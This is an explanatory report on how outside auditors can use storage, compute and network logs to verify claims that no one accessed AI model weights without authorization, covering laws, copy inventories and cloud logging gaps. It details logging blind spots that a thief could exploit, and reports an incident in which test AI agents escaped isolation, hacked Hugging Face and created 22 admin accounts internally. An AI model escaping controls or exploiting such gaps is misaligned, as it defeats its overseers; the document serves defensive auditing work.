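# Weight-Access Logs as Evidence for Outside Reviewers: Completeness and Integrity

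## Weight-access logs and the people who review them

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. AI developers say that only certain people and systems can access the weights of their strongest models, and that no one else has done so. An outside reviewer, meaning an auditor, evaluator or regulator who does not work for the developer, has to decide whether to believe them. The main evidence is the weight-access log, meaning any record in storage, compute, network or key systems that shows a person or system accessing the weights.

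Someone who steals model weights copies the files and leaves the originals in place, so the developer cannot discover the theft by checking for missing files. The logs are the most likely place to find a trace of it. The developer also cannot undo the theft. A stolen password stops working once the company changes it, but stolen weights still run on the thief's machines even if the company trains a new model. The thief can also duplicate the weights for the price of disk space, so if the thief hands back a drive, nobody can check that it held the only copy.

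### What a log entry contains

A log is a file or database to which software adds an entry whenever a certain kind of event happens. A useful entry records who acted, what they did, when, from where, and with what result. The result is easy to overlook, but it may be the only field that distinguishes a refused attempt to read the weights from a successful one.

No single system records an entire access. The identity system checks who is signing in and issues a temporary credential. The compute system starts jobs on machines. The storage system holds the files and sends out their contents, while the key system controls the keys that decrypt them. Network equipment carries the data and records which addresses exchanged data and how much.

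Take an invented company, the example developer. It has one model of 2 terabytes, in 2,000 files of 1 gigabyte each, and 1,000 machines load that model to serve customers. It also makes an absence-of-access finding: a statement that no unauthorized access to the weights took place in a stated period, here the past 12 months. One morning an engineer called M. Okafor starts a job that loads the weights onto a machine. For the reading of a single file, the five systems might produce these entries:

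| System | Who | What | When | From where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | m.okafor | signed in, obtained credential C-58 for the role "model-loader" | 09:14:02 | laptop, 10.2.8.15 | success |
| Compute | credential C-58 | started job 7731 on machine gpu-412 | 09:15:40 | laptop, 10.2.8.15 | running |
| Storage | model-loader, credential C-58 | read file weights/part-0007 | 09:15:58 | gpu-412, 10.8.4.12 | success, 1 GB sent |
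| Encryption keys | storage service, for model-loader | decrypted with key W-1 | 09:15:58 | storage service, 10.8.1.5 | success |
| Network | 10.8.4.12 | received 1 GB from 10.8.1.5 | 09:15:58 to 09:16:01 | internal link | closed normally |

Only the identity entry contains a person's name. The storage entry has a role and a credential number, so a reviewer can connect it to Okafor only by finding C-58 in the identity log. If ten engineers shared one permanent credential, the reviewer couldn't make that connection, and the storage log would show only that somebody with the right permission read the file. The network entry contains no file name or person's name, but it comes from different equipment, so it would still show a gigabyte leaving the storage address if someone had switched off the storage log. None of the five entries shows what happened to the data once it was in the machine's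 memory.

The volume of log entries is also a problem. If each of the 1,000 machines reads all 2,000 files, one round of loading produces 2 million storage entries. A thief who reads the whole model once with a valid credential adds 2,000 more, or 0.1%, and those entries look much like the rest.

### Three questions about any log

A reviewer of any system's log has to ask whether the system recorded the event, whether the developer kept the record, and whether anyone has altered it.

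A log can be good at recording events but bad at keeping the entries or protecting them from alteration, because different settings, and often different people, determine each. Engineers choose which kinds of event the system records. A deletion schedule, which somebody may have chosen to save money on storage, determines how long entries are kept. Permissions determine who can edit or delete them.

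Suppose the example developer keeps its storage log for two years in a place where nobody can change it, but the log covers only the creation and deletion of files. The log can't show whether someone stole the weights, because stealing them means reading them. Now suppose the log covers every read and nobody can edit it, but entries expire after 90 days. The developer then has evidence for only the last quarter of its 12-month claim. Finally, suppose the log covers every read and the developer keeps the entries for the full year, but the storage administrators can edit them. An administrator who copied the weights could also have deleted the 2,000 lines that showed it.

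A little arithmetic shows how the answers combine. Let *r* be the share of accesses that the system records, *k* the share of those records that still exist when the reviewer arrives, and *u* the share of the surviving records that nobody has altered or removed. The chance that the reviewer has a true entry for a given access is then

*r* × *k* × *u*.

If 95% of accesses are recorded, records are kept for 90 of 365 days, and none are altered, the product is 0.95 × 0.247 × 1, or about 23%. This figure holds if accesses are spread evenly over the year and over the possible routes to the weights. A thief who knows how the logging works will pick an unlogged route, so *r* is zero for that access.

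Strength on one factor does not make up for weakness on another. Some developers seal their logs with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone changes the file. A seal computed at midnight lets a reviewer detect later edits, but it does not reveal entries that the system never wrote or that someone deleted before then. An empty stretch in a log looks the same whether nothing happened, the system failed to record activity, a scheduled deletion removed the entries, or a person deleted them.

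### Who the outside reviewers are

People outside the company can examine its logs only if a law, a contract or the company's own promise gives them access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that such a reviewer would ideally be an independent third party who verifies developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They include model theft among the risks that these audits should cover. They also grade audits by assurance level, and think it is not yet feasible to reach the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

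Outside assurance is narrower in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that it consists largely of tests of particular model capabilities and safeguards, together with general security certificates. They place logging, access controls and weight protection in a different layer, the systems around the model, and point out that controls on a model's behavior do not stop someone from copying its weights. An evaluator who shows that a model refuses to help with a weapon therefore still does not know who has a copy of the model.

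The same limit seems to apply to the US government's testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), these allow for evaluating models before release and assessing them afterward. The agreements give the center a reason to be in contact with the developers, but not obviously a right to read their access records.

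The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, gives outside reviewers their clearest right of access in American law. Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and comply with a safety framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The framework must cover ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

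The Illinois law covers weight security but does not mention logs. An auditor could obtain them, if at all, through the right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, on security terms that the developer may set. If the developer promises in its framework that only certain roles can read the weights, the auditor would probably need access logs to check that promise. If the framework describes locked server rooms and staff vetting but does not specify who can read the weights, the argument for obtaining logs is weaker. Even then, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may be enough to justify access to the logs. The Act also does not define "unreleased", so a developer could argue that the weights of a model already on sale to customers fall outside the topic. The more natural reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer distributes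 the files.

Two other provisions of the Act bear on a finding that nobody accessed the weights. The first prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It may well cover a public claim that nobody took the weights, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that honestly searched a poor log has some protection. The second requires developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state. The category for unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, applies only if the result is death or bodily injury. A developer therefore need not report a theft under that category if it has not yet hurt anyone, and a reviewer cannot take the absence of a report as support for a clean log.

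**California and New York.** California's SB 53 is the older law, and much of the Illinois text follows it. Its list of framework topics includes the same item on unreleased weights (Mayer Brown, 2025). Its definition of a critical safety incident also covers access to weights and their exfiltration. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some incident categories to those that cause actual harm. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same core requirements, including weight security, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

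Neither law requires a third-party audit, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts them with Illinois's law on this point. Outsiders in those states can read what a developer publishes about protecting its weights, but these laws don't give them an auditor's right to check that description against a log.

**The European Union.** Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty very likely covers the weights. Under Article 91, the European Commission, as regulator, can demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so. These articles do not name weight-access logs, but the Commission could request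 them. The voluntary Code of Practice under the Act is more detailed, and its measures include a list of where weights are. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code makes the company responsible for assigning assurance work and reporting the results to its board, and places no direct obligation on an outside assurance provider.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of it. The auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text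 reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

That could describe an audit of weight-access logs, but the controls mainly concern the models' capabilities and alignment, and whether the models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Those words would cover a model that copied its own weights out of the company, but probably not an employee who did the same. The commitments do not mention weights or logs, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Until 2028, the accord is still the nearest thing the United States has to a general commitment to outside audits, and a reviewer who wants to see access logs under it will have to negotiate for them.

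Congress might not let the Illinois audit stand in its present form. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. On November 19, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline of a rewrite that would leave in place state laws more protective than the bill. The rewrite's full text was not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

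The Illinois law lets developers comply through a federal regime instead, but only if that regime includes independent audits at least as strict as the law's own. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe a possible stronger federal regime, with mandatory security standards, in-person inspections and penetration tests in which government officials try to break in. It would need an act of Congress. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law as of December 2, 2026.

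## Listing every copy of the weights and every route to it

Suppose the example developer tells a reviewer, "Access to our model weights is restricted and logged." No log entry could contradict that sentence. If the reviewer found an unknown person's credential in the storage log, the developer could answer that access was restricted, though imperfectly, and that the log had recorded it. So before opening any log, the reviewer has to get the developer to commit to a claim that a log entry could disprove.

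### Writing a claim that a log could contradict

A model usually exists as several sets of files. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from which training can resume after a failure. Later it may make fine-tuned versions for particular uses, and compressed versions that store each number in fewer bits. If the example developer uses 16 bits per number, an 8-bit version of its 2-terabyte model is 1 terabyte and a 4-bit version is half a terabyte. Either might be nearly as useful to a thief as the original. The claim should therefore cover checkpoints and derived versions, or list any exclusions with the reasons for them. A developer could reasonably exclude a checkpoint from the first days of training, when the model could do very little.

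The claim also needs a list of copies, with a location, an owner, and dates of creation and deletion for each. Without the dates, the list will omit a copy that existed from March to June, even though someone could have stolen it in April. The period the claim covers needs exact start and end times in one time zone, because different systems may have their clocks set differently. If the company finished training 14 months ago and its claim covers the last 12 months, it has made no claim about the first two months after training.

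Besides reading a file, a person can copy files between two storage locations without downloading them, restore a backup, take a snapshot of a disk, or change the permissions so that somebody else can read the files later. The claim should cover all of these. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) also lists model distillation as a threat, in which an attacker trains a new model on the outputs of the old one. The claim can't cover this attack, because the attacker never touches the files and a weight-access log won't record it.

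"Unauthorized" is the hardest word to define. An engineer with permission to load the model for customers can use it to take a copy home. If "unauthorized" only means "without permission in the access system", the company's claim remains true after that theft. A better definition ties each access to a purpose by counting it as authorized only if it belongs to an approved job or a written request. The reviewer can then ask why M. Okafor started job 7731, and somebody has to produce the approval.

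The last items to list are the actors, which include employees, contractors, and the service accounts that programs use to sign in. Service accounts probably do most of the reading. In the example, machines using the "model-loader" role generate nearly all of the 2 million entries in a round of loading. For each service account, the list should name a responsible person and every person and program that can use it.

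AI agents, meaning programs in which a model takes actions with software tools, need their own entries. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on July 19 other agents inside OpenAI's own systems gained administrator control of a cluster of machines and obtained credentials for the services that manage the company's secrets and cloud identities. OpenAI's account of this activity doesn't describe any copying of weights, but its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A list of actors drawn from staff records and access requests would have missed all 22, so the reviewer should get a list from the identity systems of every account that existed during the period, including deleted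 ones.

The list should also include cloud-provider staff, since some of them may be able to reach the machines and software that the developer's own systems run on. A short list is easier for a reviewer to check, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how short it needs to be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company sharply cuts the number of authorized people, for instance to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

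After all this, the example developer's claim might read:

> From 00:00 UTC on October 1, 2025, to 24:00 UTC on September 30, 2026, no person or program outside List B read, copied, restored, exported or decrypted any copy of Model M, its checkpoints or its derived versions. List A names every such copy. Every access by a person or program on List B was part of an approved job or request.

A single read by an account outside List B would refute it, and so would a copy missing from List A.

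### The example developer's routes

List A has 24 stored copies: the main one, a replica in a second region, a backup, an 8-bit version, 19 training checkpoints, and a copy held by a cloud partner that sells access to the model. There are also working copies on the disks and in the memory of the 1,000 machines that serve customers. The reviewer has to work out how someone could access each of these copies and which system would record that access.

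| Route | System that would record it | Who holds the record | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in main storage | Storage log | Developer's security team | Nobody switched on the logging of reads |
| Read the replica | Second region's storage log | Developer's security team | Logging settings differ between regions |
| Restore the backup elsewhere | Backup system's log | Developer's IT team | Entry shows the restore, but not later reads of the restored files |
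| Attach a disk snapshot to another machine | Compute log | Developer's infrastructure team | No entry for each file read |
| Copy files from a serving machine's disk | Operating-system log on that machine | Developer's infrastructure team | Log disappears when the team replaces the machine |
| Read a job's memory, or a crash dump (a file of a failed program's memory) | Operating-system and debugging logs | Developer's infrastructure team | Many setups don't record memory reads |
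| Take a checkpoint or the 8-bit version | Research cluster's storage and job logs | Developer's research team | Shared accounts and looser permissions |
| Copy from the cloud partner | Partner's storage and compute logs | Cloud partner | Contract gives the reviewer no right to see them |
| Use a cloud-provider employee's access | Provider's internal administration log | Cloud provider | Developer receives a summary, or nothing |
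| Remove a drive from the data center | Door, camera and equipment-disposal records | Data-center operator | No software records the theft |

The gaps in the last column are weaknesses to look for first, though another developer may have different ones. The developer holds the records for seven of the ten routes, spread across four teams. For the other three, the reviewer needs cooperation from companies that may have no contract with the reviewer. It is best to arrange that cooperation before the review starts, because a cloud provider has little reason to hurry.

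A route that nobody thought of is worse than a route with a poor log, because the unlisted route may well have an *r* (the share of accesses recorded) of zero. One way to find missing routes is to ask engineers on each team how they would get the weights by tonight if the normal method were down, and add their workarounds to the list.

### Testing the list of copies

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how a careful search can miss a copy. The company had strong reasons to find every version of the research model that had done most of the damage, and teams from across the company worked on the response with outside experts. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads involving that family of models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 29, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had identified only after the lockdown. That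 checkpoint had been receiving little traffic.

This is a single case, and the search was partly for running systems to switch off. OpenAI may have had the checkpoint in a storage inventory all along. But the company found it late even though it was in use, and a copy that nobody runs produces no traffic that could reveal it. If OpenAI had told a reviewer on July 24 that it had locked down every checkpoint in the family, it would have been wrong, even if nobody had stolen anything.

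A reviewer should treat any list of copies as the copies found so far, and ask who searched, when, and how. If another copy turns up later, a finding that no one accessed the weights doesn't cover that copy until someone has checked its logs for the whole period.

A reviewer can start with the procedure in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), in which auditors obtain an inventory of the models developed or changed during the audit period and check it against training job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. The inventory is used to choose models for a review of development practices, so it lists models rather than copies of their weights. One model can have dozens of copies, and to find them the reviewer needs records written by people who didn't compile the inventory.

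**Storage listings** are the most direct of these. The reviewer asks for every storage location that holds more than, say, 100 gigabytes, whatever its name, and sorts the results by size. For the example developer, anything near 2 terabytes, 1 terabyte or half a terabyte needs an explanation. So does anything several times larger, since a training checkpoint often includes extra values that the training program needs to resume. A folder of 2,000 files of equal size is suspicious even if its name is "old-logs". The reviewer can also compare cryptographic fingerprints, which match for identical files whatever their names. Compressing or re-encrypting a file changes its fingerprint, so size is still worth checking.

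A listing covers only the accounts that the person running it can see. **Billing records** help because the cloud provider produces them and they should include every account the company pays for. Comparing storage volumes is more useful than comparing charges. At an illustrative price of $23 per terabyte per month, a spare 2-terabyte copy of the model adds $46, too little to stand out in a large company's bill. But if List A and the other known files explain 60 terabytes in an account and the provider charged for 62, the extra 2 terabytes need an explanation. The method is weak for short-lived copies, because 2 terabytes kept for one day of a 30-day month add less than 0.07 terabytes to the monthly average. It also fails for machines the company owns, where the reviewer would need purchase and equipment records instead.

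**Job configurations** can reveal copies that no longer exist. The configuration for a job that loads a model specifies where the files are, and the company may keep it long after deleting the files. The reviewer collects every location from which a job loaded weights in the 12 months and checks that each one is on List A. An engineer who copied files by hand may leave no configuration.

**Backup catalogs**, which list what a backup system holds, can reveal copies of the weights that remain after the originals are deleted. If the system backs up whole disks, however, the catalog may list only the disks' names, so the reviewer has to ask which disks held weights on the day the backup ran.

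Comparing two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose List A has 24 stored copies and an independent search finds 20, of which 18 are on List A. The search found 18 of the 24 listed copies, or 75%. If it was equally good at finding unlisted ones, its 20 copies are 75% of the total, and the total is

24 × 20 / 18 ≈ 26.7.

The two lists together contain 26 copies, so the estimate suggests that about one more exists. The estimate is reliable only if the two lists miss copies independently, which is doubtful here. A copy in a forgotten account will probably be missing from both, and someone hiding a copy will try to keep it off both, so the true number is probably higher. The six listed copies that the search missed are also worth checking. The search missed the partner's copy because it is in the partner's account, but the other five may be in a part of the company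 that the search never reached.

### Fewer copies and a registry of them

All of this is easier if there are few copies to find. In 2024, RAND recommended that developers centralize all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. It put this measure at the second of its five security levels and called it a prerequisite for many other controls. The third level, the first to address theft by insiders, adds restricted management of weight storage and requires authorized users to work through software that makes copying harder. RAND also warned that a thief can take the weights from an extra, less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected.

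Later work has kept this approach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases a data-center security standard on RAND's fifth level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that weights "can be centralized and secured", whereas the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

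That is true of stored weights, but it takes effort. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations only after the incident. Centralizing storage also doesn't reduce the number of working copies. The example developer could cut its 24 stored copies to three and would still have to load the model onto 1,000 machines. Even RAND's fifth level, which would keep weights on a network isolated from the outside world, makes an exception for production use.

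The EU Code of Practice's measures for unreleased models include "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored", intended to ensure accountability for every stored copy. The Code also provides for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. For the list of actors, companies that sign the Code are to explicitly authorize the people and software that need access to the weights, and to check those authorizations at least every six months. The Code treats models that copy themselves out of the company as insider threats, which is another reason to put AI agents on List B.

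The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that don't sign the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs can replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the substitute in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. A reviewer of a signatory can therefore ask for either the registry or that justification, but the registry is internal and the Code doesn't give every outside reviewer a right to see it. The registry covers places where the company stores weights, so even a complete one could omit copies in a running machine's memory.

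## Checking that storage logs record reads

Once the reviewer has a list of copies, the next step is to find out whether the storage service logged reads of each one. By default, cloud storage from Amazon, Google and Microsoft does not log reads, so the customer has to have turned that logging on.

### Control-plane and data-plane logs

Cloud storage keeps files in named containers called buckets. Control-plane operations manage a bucket, for example by creating it, deleting it or changing who may use it. Data-plane operations, such as uploading and reading, act on the files inside. Copying weights out of a bucket is a data-plane operation, though a thief may need a control-plane operation first to get permission.

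Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, logs both kinds with a service called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail records bucket-level operations by default and shows customers the last 90 days of them, but it does not record requests for individual files. To log those requests, the customer has to set up a trail, which is a standing instruction to record and deliver certain events. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, the customer must explicitly add each type of resource to the trail and pay extra. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends doing this for any bucket with sensitive data.

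Google divides its records in much the same way. Customers can't turn off its Admin Activity logs, which record control-plane changes. Reads go in the Data Access logs, which are off by default for everything except some services of BigQuery, a data-analysis product, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has separate log categories for reads, writes and deletions. According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, Azure doesn't collect or store these logs until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" that sends them somewhere. The customer has to do this for each storage account and each category. A Microsoft support page describes a storage account where reads and writes reached the log but deletions never did, so a reviewer who finds one category working can't assume that the others are.

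A developer using any of these providers could therefore truthfully tell a reviewer that its storage has audit logging, even if the logs record no reads.

### What one download leaves behind

If someone uses a "model-loader" credential to download the file weights/part-0007 to a laptop, the resulting log entry depends on the provider and the settings. Besides CloudTrail, the table includes AWS server access logs, which record requests to a bucket separately.

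| Configuration | What it records about the download |
|---|---|
| AWS, no trail | Nothing |
| AWS, trail for write events only | Nothing |
| AWS, trail that includes reads of this bucket | File, credential, address and time, within minutes |
| AWS, server access logs only | Usually an entry within a few hours, but AWS doesn't guarantee one |
| Google Cloud, default settings | Nothing |
| Google Cloud, Data Access logs on for reads | File, account, address and time, within seconds |
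| Azure, default settings | No entry, but the download adds to per-minute totals of requests and bytes |
| Azure, diagnostic setting that includes reads | File, address and time, with either a user's identifier or a hash of a key |

For the last row, Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* shows that an entry identifies the user if they signed in with their own account. But if they used the storage account's shared key, the entry contains only a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key, which is the same for everyone who uses that key.

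Google's logs can show a reviewer that a file was read without showing who read it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* says that when a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's own console, the log entry omits the user's email address and network address.

The default logs can still provide evidence of a possible theft. If a thief gave an outside account permission to read the bucket, copied the files, and removed the permission 40 minutes later, the control-plane log would contain both permission changes. The reviewer would learn that an outsider could have read the weights during those 40 minutes, but not whether anyone did.

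### Gaps that remain after reads are on

AWS customers use selectors, which are filtering rules, to choose the events a trail records. In one AWS example, a customer logs only write events for a folder called "my-images", so the trail doesn't record when someone reads a file in that folder. A selector can also limit a trail to certain buckets. In the *WKLD.07* procedure, customers clear the boxes that cover all current and future buckets, then choose buckets one at a time. The trail then covers the chosen buckets, but if a researcher copies a checkpoint to a new bucket a month later, it won't record who reads that copy.

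A selector can also exclude a particular identity, and Google has a similar feature called exempted principals. Developers are probably most tempted to exclude the model-loader role, because it produces nearly all the entries and leaving it out makes the log much smaller. This is also the worst exclusion, since a thief with a model-loader credential then leaves no entry. In Google Cloud, a project administrator can't switch off logging that the wider organization has switched on, but can still add names to the exemption list, so the reviewer needs to see that list at every level.

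**Regions and accounts.** A trail that covers only one region won't record reads of a replica in another. If the example developer adds its cloud partner's bucket to its own trail, the trail records only requests from the developer's account. The partner owns the bucket, so a trail in the partner's account can record everyone's requests. The reviewer therefore needs the partner's log to check all reads of that copy.

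**Storage classes.** A developer whose machines have to load weights quickly might use S3 Express One Zone, a fast AWS storage class. CloudTrail can log reads of files in this class, a feature that AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* announced on July 9, 2024. According to an older China edition of AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, it cannot, but that page is probably out of date, because another China page, AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*, describes how to log these files. If a developer keeps weights in a China region, the reviewer should ask to see an actual read entry. Elsewhere, the risk is in the settings. Only the newer "advanced" selectors cover this class, so a trail with basic selectors can record every read in the ordinary buckets but none in the fast ones.

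Once an administrator sets up replication, the storage service copies the files itself. CloudTrail has a preset selector that excludes events initiated by AWS services, which could remove the log entries for those copies. The new copies also need their own read logging. AWS also lets programs read the blocks of a disk snapshot directly. CloudTrail classes these reads under a separate resource type, so a trail that covers every file in every bucket still omits them unless an engineer has added that type.

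Google's audit logs do not track access to files that a customer has made public. Someone with enough permission could make the bucket public, download the weights from anywhere, and make it private again. Even with Data Access logs on, the audit logs would show only the two permission changes. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* describes separate hourly logs that do cover public downloads, including the bytes sent, but the customer has to set them up for each bucket.

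**Time-limited links.** All three providers let customers create temporary links that allow anyone who has them to download a file without signing in. Someone with the right key can usually create a link without contacting the storage service, so its creation may not be logged. If read logging is on, the download should leave an entry, but the entry will identify the account or key used to create the link, not the person who downloaded the file. The best clue to that person's identity is then the network address. In Google Cloud, whoever creates the link can also include a label, such as the recipient's name, that appears in the log entry.

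AWS doesn't charge to deliver server access logs to a bucket, which makes them attractive for busy storage. But AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* describes delivery as "best-effort" and says the log "is not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Entries may arrive late, twice or not at all, although AWS says it rarely loses or duplicates them.

That can be good enough for other purposes. *S3 server access logs at scale* (2025), from the review website Yelp, explains that the company uses these logs to find and delete files nobody reads. Yelp accepts the occasional missing entry because it waits much longer than the longest delay before deleting anything, and because it deletes files in whole groups, so a mistake would happen only if every file in a group were missing from the log.

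Checking for theft is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that one entry in a thousand goes missing. When the example developer's machines load the model, the log will be short by about 2,000 entries, the same number that a thief adds by reading the whole model once. The reviewer then can't detect the theft by comparing the number of entries with the number expected. Random losses wouldn't hide the theft, since about 1,998 of the thief's 2,000 entries would remain in the log. But a failure that lost a whole batch of entries could hide it if that batch contained all of the thief's entries.

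AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging access to files, but server access logs are worth running too. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* notes that server access logs include requests with invalid credentials, whereas CloudTrail does not deliver entries for them. A reviewer therefore cannot use a CloudTrail log to rule out failed attempts to get in with invalid credentials.

### Finding 2,000 reads among millions

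Suppose the example developer has closed all these gaps. Each job start still adds 2 million reads to the log, so weekly restarts add 104 million over the 12 months the claim covers. Stealing one copy adds 2,000 reads, about 0.002% of that number. The real numbers could be much larger, because programs often read a big file in pieces and each piece is a separate request. With 100 pieces per file, a job start adds 200 million events and a theft adds 200,000.

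The log therefore always contains reads, and "no unauthorized access" means that someone classified all 104 million of them as authorized. The reviewer has to examine the rules for classifying reads as closely as the log.

Under the claim that the developer made, a read is authorized only if someone on the list of permitted people and programs made it as part of an approved job or request. The reviewer can check four things about each read:

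1. Is the account on the list?
2. Does the network address belong to a machine that the job was using?
3. Did the read happen while the job was loading the model?
4. Did that machine read each file only as many times as the job required?

Each check catches a different kind of theft. An outsider who uses an unlisted account fails the first. Someone who takes a model-loader credential and reads the files from a laptop passes the first but fails the second. An engineer who signs in to machine gpu-412 during loading and reads the files there passes the first three but fails the fourth, because gpu-412 then has 4,000 reads instead of the expected 2,000.

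The fourth check can miss an insider's reads because programs also repeat reads that fail partway. If one read in a thousand needs repeating, each weekly start produces about 2,000 legitimate repeats. An insider who copied about 40 files a week, always during loading, would have the whole model in a year and would add only 2% to the repeats. The reviewer could still look for a machine or an engineer that appears in the repeats unusually often. But if the insider copies the files from the machine's own disk after the job has loaded them, the storage log will show no extra reads.

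Matching reads to jobs is easier if each log entry contains a job number. Google Cloud lets a program attach labels like this to its requests, but the program supplies the label, so a thief can copy the number of a real job. The reviewer should confirm in the compute log that the job existed and was running on the machine that made the request.

Cost is not a good excuse for skipping any of this. At $1 per million data events, a price that sysdesign-wiki quotes from Yelp's post, the developer would pay $2 per job start, or $104 a year. Even if each file were read in 100 pieces, the bill would be $10,400 a year, excluding log storage. A trail that also covered training data might record many billions of reads, so a developer has a fair reason to log only some buckets, but those should include every bucket that holds weights.

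### What to ask for about the settings

A developer may offer a screenshot of a settings page with logging switched on. That doesn't tell the reviewer about exclusions, other copies or last March. For each location on the list of copies, the reviewer should ask for:

- the provider, account, region and storage class, and whether the copy is in a bucket, on a disk or in a snapshot;
- the complete logging settings, exported while the reviewer watches, with all selectors, exemption lists and diagnostic settings, including those that apply to the whole organization;
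- the destination of the logs, and any rule that discards entries on the way (Google customers can have Data Access logging on and still tell the logging service to exclude those entries);
- a real entry for a read of that copy from near the start of the claim period, and another from near the end;
- every change to the logging settings during the period, with the time, the person who made it and the reason.

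The reviewer also needs Google's Private Logs Viewer role to see Data Access logs in their default location. The ordinary Logs Viewer role doesn't give access to them, so a reviewer with only that role could search for reads, find none, and wrongly conclude that there weren't any.

Of these items, developers are least likely to have the history of changes ready, but the claim depends on it. Copying the 2-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes, so an administrator could remove reads from the selector at 2:00 one morning in March, copy the weights, and restore the setting by 3:00. A reviewer checking the settings in October would see nothing wrong, and monthly screenshots would not reveal the change either.

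Changes to logging settings are control-plane operations, so a reviewer can look for them in the control-plane log. Google stores these settings in the same policy that controls permissions, and changes to it should appear in the Admin Activity logs, which customers can't disable. In AWS, the default history is too short. A reviewer who arrives on October 1, 2026, can see back only to July 3, so the first nine months of the period covered by the claim are missing unless the developer already had a trail that kept control-plane events.

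Many companies also keep their settings as files in a code repository that records every edit. The edit history is useful for finding out who approved a change and why. But the files show the settings engineers meant to apply, and an administrator may be able to change the live setting by hand without touching the repository.

The times in the history are also inexact, because AWS may log some requests and miss others for about an hour after a customer switches on server access logging. The reviewer should therefore add an hour to any gap in those logs.

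For any period when read logging was off for a copy, *r*, the share of accesses recorded, is zero. The developer then has to find another record that covers that time or exclude it from its claim. On Azure, it might use the automatic totals of data leaving the storage account. If 2 terabytes left at 2:30 in the morning and no job was loading the model, the transfer needs an explanation.

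## Checking memory dumps, debugging tools and copies made during jobs

After job 7731 loaded the model onto machine gpu-412, anyone with enough access to that machine could read its copy of the weights without adding an entry to the storage log.

### Where the weights go after a job reads them

A job often saves the files to the machine's local disk so that it can restart without downloading them again. The program then reads them into main memory and copies them to the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. If gpu-412 has eight accelerators, each holds about 250 gigabytes of the model. Machines may also send weights to each other, and a training job regularly saves checkpoints to storage.

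| Where the weights are | What would record someone reading or copying them |
|---|---|
| Local disk | Operating-system log, if engineers set it to record file reads |
| Main memory | Usually nothing, though some systems can log one program opening another's memory |
| Accelerator memory | Usually nothing |
| Transfers between machines | Network counters, which show how much data moved but not what it was |
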